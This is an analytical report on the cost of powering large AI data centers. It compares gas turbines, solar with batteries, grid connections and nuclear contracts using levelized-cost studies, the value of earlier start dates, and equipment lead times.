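S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) gives gas a much larger advantage. It compares two ways to power a hypothetical 627 MW data center in West Texas from 2028. A combined-cycle plant costs $61/MWh, and solar with a ten-hour battery costs $130/MWh before any tax credits. The solar option has 2,705 MW of panels and a 903 MW battery that can run the site for about 14 hours.

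S&P Global assumes that all the solar power passes through the battery, which loses 20% of it, but the data center could use daytime power directly. If it met 40% of its demand this way, the site would need about 8% fewer panels. This would cut the $4.9 billion equipment cost by roughly $240 million, which would hardly affect the comparison.

Neither option would fully power the data center all year. S&P Global sized the solar system on average output, and acknowledges that it would fall short during several days of cloud or snow. The gas option is a single plant that would be out of service for up to 9% of the year, or 788 hours, including maintenance. A second identical plant would cover nearly all of those hours. At a 7.7% cost of capital over 20 years, adding it would raise the cost of gas power to about $89/MWh, still well below the cost of power from the solar system.

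Holding solar to a strict reliability target widens the gap. For a West Texas data center with a 131 MW design load, Newkirk and colleagues estimate that solar with batteries costs $330/MWh at 99% uptime. A design that uses direct current (DC) throughout would cost $270/MWh. Panels produce DC, and batteries and chips run on it, so this design avoids the inverters that convert power to the alternating current used on the grid. But some of the protective equipment it needs isn't yet on the market, so $330 is the safer figure for a site being built soon.

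The 90% solar system in the December 2024 study costs a third as much. Newkirk and colleagues started partly from that study's cost calculator, but the two models differ in several assumptions. The most important difference is probably that the earlier system has gas generators for cloudy weeks.

Newkirk and colleagues agree with S&P Global that gas is usually cheaper for large sites. In eastern Colorado, gas power costs $250–300/MWh at 10–20 MW and falls by about $150/MWh as sites grow to 320 MW. At about 30 MW, it costs the same as power from the DC solar system. Grid power is generally cheaper than either, although Newkirk and colleagues leave out the cost of network upgrades.

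### The value of starting earlier

They find that solar has an advantage only after they add the cost of delay. They value each GPU-hour at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. Eight H100s and their supporting hardware draw an average of 7.3 kW, so a megawatt-hour powers about $2,600 worth of computing, far more than the electricity costs. At that rental price, a year's delay for 100,000 GPUs costs $2.1 billion.

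The model adds this loss to the numerator of the LCOE formula. In the model, solar takes two years, gas about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the region. Under these assumptions, DC solar is the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid in nearly all the rest. If gas takes three years instead, solar's share falls to 56% and gas is cheapest in 35%. These percentages are shares of the map's area, so empty land in Nevada counts as much as an equal area of northern Virginia, where data centers cluster.

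For many companies, the calculation probably overstates the cost of waiting. It assumes that the owner buys the GPUs when the power project starts and leaves them idle until it finishes. A company expecting power in four years could order them later or use them elsewhere in the meantime. The rental price also has to cover the cost of buying and running the chips, so the owner loses less than the full rent. At the median location, the grid becomes cheaper than DC solar if a GPU-hour is worth less than $1.61, about a third below the $2.40 rental price. A leading AI company, however, might value early computing at far more than the rental price.

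The same reasoning can set the reliability target. Raising uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about $200/MWh in extra computing, which exceeds the added cost in every climate zone tested except Seattle's. Raising it further to 99.9% isn't worthwhile in any zone tested. This supports designing a training site for 99%, but a data center serving customers may lose more from an outage than the rent on its chips.

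### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Site | Reliability | Gas ($/MWh) | Solar with batteries ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baranko and colleagues | Mainly US Southwest | Gas generators back up solar | 86 | 109, with 10% gas |
| S&P Global | 627 MW, West Texas | Sized on averages, no backup | 61 | 130 |
| Newkirk and colleagues | 131 MW peak, West Texas | 99% of hours | Not reported for this site | 270 (DC) or 330 |

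Required uptime and the use of backup gas explain much of the spread in solar costs. Location matters nearly as much. Newkirk and colleagues found that among sites that must meet the same 99% uptime target, costs for the middle 90% of sites span a range of about $400/MWh.

For gas, the main differences are fuel price and plant size. The eastern Colorado case uses a gas price of $7.70/MMBtu, more than twice Lazard's $3.45. Smaller sites have to use simple-cycle turbines, which waste their exhaust heat and burn about 11.6 MMBtu/MWh. At the Colorado gas price, their fuel alone costs about $89/MWh, more than S&P Global's total for a combined-cycle plant. Newkirk and colleagues find that combined-cycle plants are worthwhile only above roughly 180 MW, and only where gas is expensive.

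A change in the gas price or turbine price alone would have to be large to reverse the ranking in the S&P Global comparison. At a typical combined-cycle heat rate of 6.5 MMBtu/MWh, the gas price would have to rise by more than $10/MMBtu to close the $69/MWh gap. Turbine prices have less effect, since another $1,000/kW would add about $12/MWh, and the study already assumes $2,293/kW, close to recent quotes.

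A tax credit worth 30% of the equipment cost would lower solar to about $99/MWh. Replacing S&P Global's battery price of about $210/kWh with Lazard's $270–365/kWh for four-hour batteries would raise solar to roughly $141–159/MWh. No plausible change in a single input reverses this ranking. A forecaster who expects large off-grid sites to choose solar therefore needs a reason other than energy cost, such as an earlier start or a carbon commitment.

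These comparisons barely cover nuclear power. Heatmap compares the $109/MWh solar system with an estimated $130/MWh for restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, but at Lazard's estimate of $71/MWh for restarts, the reactor would be cheaper. Newkirk and colleagues leave nuclear for future work.

### Delivery times

The models take delivery times as inputs, so they can't predict whether a developer will get the equipment on schedule. Newkirk and colleagues assume every turbine takes three years to arrive, and they don't model gas engines. Pandey and colleagues reported lead times of 15–24 months for engines, plus up to ten months to install the larger ones. Some small turbines were available within 12 months, and crews could install them in weeks. If a site can get gas equipment running within two years, solar no longer has a speed advantage and the choice depends on energy cost, which favors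 gas at most large sites.

Not every site can get gas generators that quickly, because they all order from the same few factories. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. In the Paces episode, Campbell expected gas engines to sell out next, after turbines.

SemiAnalysis lists several sources of delay besides equipment: contracts and financing, permits, fuel supply, labor and the difficulty of running without a grid connection. Air permits alone can take a year or more, even in Texas. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that large off-grid projects also face local opposition and doubts about reliability.

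Off-grid solar has a short track record at data centers. In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center running on the proposed mix of solar, batteries and gas, and suggested starting with 1 MW tests and working up to 100 MW. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes an early, small off-grid system that Crusoe developed with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos.

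Solar panels and batteries are easier to buy quickly because manufacturers make them in advance, while they build turbines to order. But the two-year estimate for solar depends on existing supply chains, and much of the battery supply comes from China. A storage expert told Newkirk and colleagues that the industry would need 18–36 months to build a new production base if export restrictions forced it to.

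## AI power forecasts and what developers are buying

Levelized cost plays a small part in the best-known forecasts of how AI companies will power their largest sites. The think tank Institute for Progress ranked sources mainly by how soon they could be built. The research group Epoch AI added up how much power the country could supply by 2030, and SemiAnalysis tracks what developers order. All three expect gas to supply much of the new power this decade, but they disagree about how scarce power will be.

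### Which sources can arrive in time

In work begun in 2024, IFP set a target of building 5 GW training clusters in the United States within five years. It favored behind-the-meter generation because a new transmission line takes ten years on average. IFP judged combined-cycle gas the best available of the sources it compared, with carbon capture to be added later. Existing nuclear plants could sell some of their output to data centers, but a large reactor started then would not run until about 2030 at the earliest. IFP called small reactors and advanced geothermal promising but unproven, and set solar aside because it is intermittent.

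In a 2025 follow-up, IFP gave solar with storage a larger role, expecting it to compete with gas later. It also calculated that 5 GW of geothermal power would require about 1,500 wells, fewer than drillers had completed in each major shale region over five years. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Energy*, IFP's Tim Fist called gas the obvious near-term answer but expected it to be obsolete within about ten years.

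The preference for on-site gas has held up well, but turbines have been harder to get than expected. By the 2025 follow-up, the largest manufacturer, GE Vernova, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Geothermal and small reactors remain marginal, and Pandey and colleagues expected neither to drive much new generation before about 2029.

IFP also warned of a national power shortage. It compared 130 GW of growth in worldwide AI demand by 2030 with 30 GW of growth in US generation, but the US figure came from the EIA's 2021 outlook, which predates the AI boom. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) disputes the idea that the US can't expand its power supply. Epoch AI argues that US supply stayed flat for decades because demand did, and flat real electricity prices support this. It then assumes that AI will need 100 GW by 2030, more than its own range of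 30–80 GW, and looks for enough supply to meet that demand.

| Source | Potential by about 2030 | Epoch AI's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over 200 GW of turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy | About 80% counts as firm, and AI gets an unknown share |
| Solar | 200 GW over five years at the 2024 pace | Perhaps a fifth, or 40 GW, can support data centers |
| Demand response | 76 GW if data centers cut yearly use by 0.25%, or 126 GW at 1% | Estimates may be too optimistic at this scale |

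Demand response means data centers draw less power when the grid is close to its peak, which frees capacity that otherwise sits unused. The 0.25% cut would come from partial reductions over about 85 hours a year.

The gas estimate is the weakest of the three because it counts turbines for the whole world. US customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If those shares also applied to the turbines the two companies plan to make from 2026 to 2030, the United States would get roughly 70 GW, less than 60 GW of it firm. Utilities and factories also want those turbines, and the last ones delivered would not be running by 2030. Epoch AI responds that AI companies can outbid other buyers.

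Epoch AI doesn't compare the sources in $/MWh. It compares generator costs only once, noting that aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, can cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants. But small simple-cycle turbines take 18–24 months from order to operation, compared with 36–48 months for large combined-cycle plants.

Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will delay data centers by months, not years. In a July 2026 update, Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) still forecast that US supply would "probably" keep up. By contrast, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the most binding constraint on US computing capacity. These positions are closer than they sound, because a delay of a few months hardly matters to a national forecast for 2030 but can cost a developer billions of dollars.

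### Power's share of data center cost

Epoch AI and IFP both argue that AI companies will pay extra for power because chips cost far more than power does. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at $45,000 per H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Power cost about 5% of the annual figure, or roughly $560 a year. At the average draw that Newkirk and colleagues assume for H100 servers, that is about $70/MWh.

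Epoch AI estimates that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power. At that ratio, tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by 18%. Based on IFP's figures, it would raise the combined cost of the data center and its power by about 10%. Developers would notice an increase of either size, but would still build a project that was otherwise worthwhile.

### The value of starting six months earlier

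SemiAnalysis goes further and argues that how soon a data center gets power matters more than what the power costs, because of the revenue at stake. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud, a company that rents out computing, can earn $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. A 1 GW site running at 90% uses 7.9 million MWh a year, so paying an extra $50/MWh for power costs about $0.4 billion a year. Starting six months earlier would bring in $5–6 billion, enough to pay that premium for 13 to 15 years.

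Like Newkirk and colleagues' cost of delay, this figure counts revenue, not profit. Epoch AI uses $30 billion as an illustrative cost for building a gigawatt of data centers, or $7.5 billion a year over four years. After paying that and another $0.4 billion a year for power, the owner keeps $2.1–4.1 billion a year before staff, financing and other costs. An owner who can postpone buying the chips therefore loses only $1–2 billion from a six-month delay.

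The revenue may also be delayed rather than lost. If the same four years of profit start six months late, the loss is the time value of the money, about $0.3–0.5 billion at a 7.7% cost of capital.

| Loss from a six-month delay | $ billion | Years of a $50/MWh premium |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue, with chips bought and idle | 5–6 | 13–15 |
| Profit only, with chip purchases postponed | 1–2 | 3–5 |
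| Time value only, with the same profit arriving later | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–1.3 |

Using idle chips at another site would reduce the loss only if that site had spare power, and SemiAnalysis expects few sites to have it. Waiting can also cost more than the table shows if a competitor wins the customers or releases a better model first.

How long the premium lasts matters as much as the length of the delay. Paying an extra $50/MWh for 20 years has a present cost of about $4 billion. Six months of revenue would cover that, and so would two years of profit, at $4–8 billion, but six months of profit would not. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers want most on-site plants running in 2027–28, while grid connections often slip toward 2030. A head start that long can justify a large premium for on-site power even when the premium is weighed against profit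 rather than revenue.

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis was using a much larger figure of $100 billion a year per gigawatt for revenue from selling access to AI models, with gross margins above 90% (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). At that rate, a $5 billion power plant pays for itself in about 20 days. The $100 billion goes to the company that sells the model, whereas the $10–12 billion goes to the company that rents out the computers.

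It is also close to a best case, since it assumes the whole gigawatt serves paying customers at current prices. AI companies use much of their computing for research, which brings in no revenue directly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $10–12 billion figure is safer for a forecast that covers more than the leading AI companies.

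SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors, so it benefits from interest in the market it describes. Its full cost comparison of on-site and grid power is behind a paywall, but its public articles acknowledge that on-site power often costs much more than grid power.

### Prices and waiting times for gas generators

Developers' purchases support the claim that they put speed first. Pandey and colleagues observe that suppliers that are still taking orders and can offer credible delivery dates tend to win deals regardless of most other specifications. Meta's on-site plant in Ohio, for instance, combines several turbine and engine models, apparently because those were available in time.

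| Generator | Installed cost ($/kW) | Wait for equipment | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial gas turbines | 1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks for small units |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 1,700–2,000 | 12–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Gas engines | 1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger units |
| Fuel cells | 3,000–4,000 | About 3 months in total | Included |
| Large combined-cycle plants | 2,400–2,600 | 3–4 years | About 2 years |

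Most of these figures come from Pandey and colleagues, but the combined-cycle cost is from Lazard and the wait is from Ontiveros and colleagues. The 90-day figure for fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, is from the bank Rabobank.

Fuel cells show why cost per kilowatt is a poor substitute for LCOE. Their higher price per kilowatt adds about $21/MWh compared with a small turbine when spread over 20 years at a 7.7% cost of capital. But they use only 6–7 MMBtu of gas per MWh, compared with about 11.6 for a small simple-cycle turbine, and this saves around $18/MWh at Lazard's gas price. Most of the remaining cost disadvantage comes from replacing the fuel stacks every five or six years.

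Fuel cells also emit far less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which makes air permits easier to get. Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, dropped its planned turbines in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead. The state's supreme court still paused the permit proceeding in August, and the pipeline company had already postponed the start of gas deliveries from August to February 2027.

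### Firm orders, announcements and operating plants

Rabobank counts over 130 GW of generation and other energy resources proposed for US data centers, with gas making up more than 80% of the behind-the-meter share. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI sites, which totaled 75 GW in September 2026, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter. They expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of operating US computing capacity by the end of the year.

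The 75 GW figure is generator capacity, which exceeds the computing it can support. A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing, to allow for cooling and spare units. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would support about 46 GW of computing, roughly 15 times what was due to be operating. OpenAI's Stargate program has a similar gap between planned and operating capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and more than 9 GW projected by 2029.

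Even a firm order doesn't guarantee that a power plant will be built. Some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them, and others are reselling equipment after their projects failed. Permits are weaker evidence than orders. One Texas developer paid $900 for a standard permit covering a 560 MW fuel-cell plant. The Nexus Hubbard campus has applied for a permit covering 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted enough gas for about 750 MW. Forecasters can put more weight on a project that has ordered equipment, secured a firm gas supply and signed a customer.

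Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that behind-the-meter plants will power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. They reason that yearly data center additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, while the grid adds only about 15–20 GW of firm capacity a year for all its customers. The forecast depends heavily on the 84 GW figure, since the grid could serve a much larger share if demand grew half as fast. On-site gas may not be enough if demand does grow as forecast. Krawczyk, in *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem*, cites a report that expects a large shortfall even with it.

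### Solar, batteries and nuclear contracts

Ontiveros and colleagues expect solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW a year to the US grid, but little of this counts as firm capacity. Gas plants also cost less to connect to the grid. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, puts the average connection cost in 2017–2022 at $253/kW for solar and $24/kW for gas. Under the financing terms used earlier, that adds about $10/MWh to the cost of solar with a 25% capacity factor and less than $1/MWh for a gas plant that runs 90% of the time.

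Crusoe and Redwood Materials' small solar-powered site in Sparks, Nevada, has 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, with the grid as backup. That is encouraging, but keeping a gigawatt site running without a grid connection would be much harder.

Developers are buying many more batteries to support other power sources. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' power draw jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which strained the gas turbines, so the company installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, reports that battery capacity at its data center clients averages half of gas capacity. S&P Global reports that Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help a utility power an Oracle data center. An LCOE table that lists storage only when paired with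 solar leaves out this demand.

Nuclear contracts for existing plants can start fairly soon but add no new generation. Amazon has a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW from the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, with deliveries reaching the full amount by 2032. Microsoft agreed to buy all the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, at above-market prices. Contracts for new designs are closer to development funding. Amazon's deal for new reactors includes a $500 million investment in the reactor company X-energy. Counting these new-design contracts alongside gas orders would greatly overstate nuclear's share of supply this decade.

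### When everyone orders gas

A published LCOE assumes a fixed turbine price, regardless of demand. That assumption is reasonable for one developer but not for a forecast of the whole industry. If many developers choose gas based on the same LCOE figures, they compete for the same factory slots. The wait for a large turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years, and Holbrook and colleagues report that the first open slots are now past 2030.

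Turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because earlier booms ended in busts. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, before orders collapsed. GE Vernova's plan to reach 24 GW a year would only return output to its 2007–2016 level. Four Western companies make most of the turbine blades, and they also supply the jet engine industry.

Turbines have sold out, but the effect shows up mostly in waiting times, so a forecaster who looked only at LCOE would see almost no change. In one resale of a turbine slot, the buyer paid 46% more than the factory price once all costs were included. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600/kW by the end of 2027. At that price, the same premium would add only about $3/MWh over 30 years, while buying a resold slot can bring delivery forward by several years.

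High demand also brings in new suppliers. Within a year, the number of manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22, most of them engine makers. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. If demand then slows, prices could fall quickly.

Fuel could be the next constraint. At the Nexus campus's rate of gas use, supplying 46 GW of data centers would take about 9 billion cubic feet a day. The pipeline under construction for the plants that will power Meta's Hyperion campus will carry 1 billion cubic feet a day. If the added demand raised gas prices, the LCOE of every gas plant would rise, including those ordered years earlier.

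### Contracts that outlast the chips

The best argument for considering LCOE is that power plants last much longer than chips. IFP puts the payback period for a gas plant at close to 20 years and the life of AI hardware at about four. Each time the owner replaces the chips, it can install the new ones at a site with cheaper power. The cost of building the old plant is already sunk, so the owner compares the plant's fuel and upkeep with the full cost of a new source.

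At current prices, that comparison still favors an efficient gas plant. The combined-cycle plant in the earlier example costs about $25/MWh to run, well below Lazard's range for new solar with storage. A small turbine uses about $40 of gas per MWh, the same as the cost of Lazard's cheapest solar without storage. Owners of small turbines therefore have more reason to add panels later and burn less gas during the day.

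Profit margins may also shrink. A $50/MWh premium is about 4% of an AI cloud's revenue, but it takes 10–19% of the profit in the calculation above. If building a gigawatt cost $40 billion instead of $30 billion, an owner with $10 billion in annual revenue would have no profit to cover the premium.

Buyers with ordinary margins are more sensitive to power prices than AI developers. A group of Utah utilities had agreed to buy power from NuScale's planned small nuclear reactors at $59/MWh. When costs rose, NuScale asked for $89/MWh and a larger commitment, and the deal collapsed.

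SemiAnalysis replies that many on-site plants are the main power source only until a grid connection arrives. The generators can then become backup, and the owner can sell or move the smaller ones. Lower reliability targets also cut costs. Many of Meta's AI data centers, for example, have an uptime target of only 99% and no backup generators.

This answers the cost objection for a plant that will run for two or three years at full price. It is less convincing for a permanent off-grid site, which has no other customer if demand for computing falls. Resale prices are high now because turbines are scarce. If AI slumped, many owners would sell at once, as turbine buyers did in the early 2000s.

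Relative costs should matter more once developers have time to choose. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) finds that, if data center demand grows quickly, supply bottlenecks keep substantial new generation off the grid until after 2030, and existing gas and coal plants run more in the meantime. By 2035, solar and wind dominate new capacity if market conditions favor them, while gas dominates if it is cheap and clean power is expensive.
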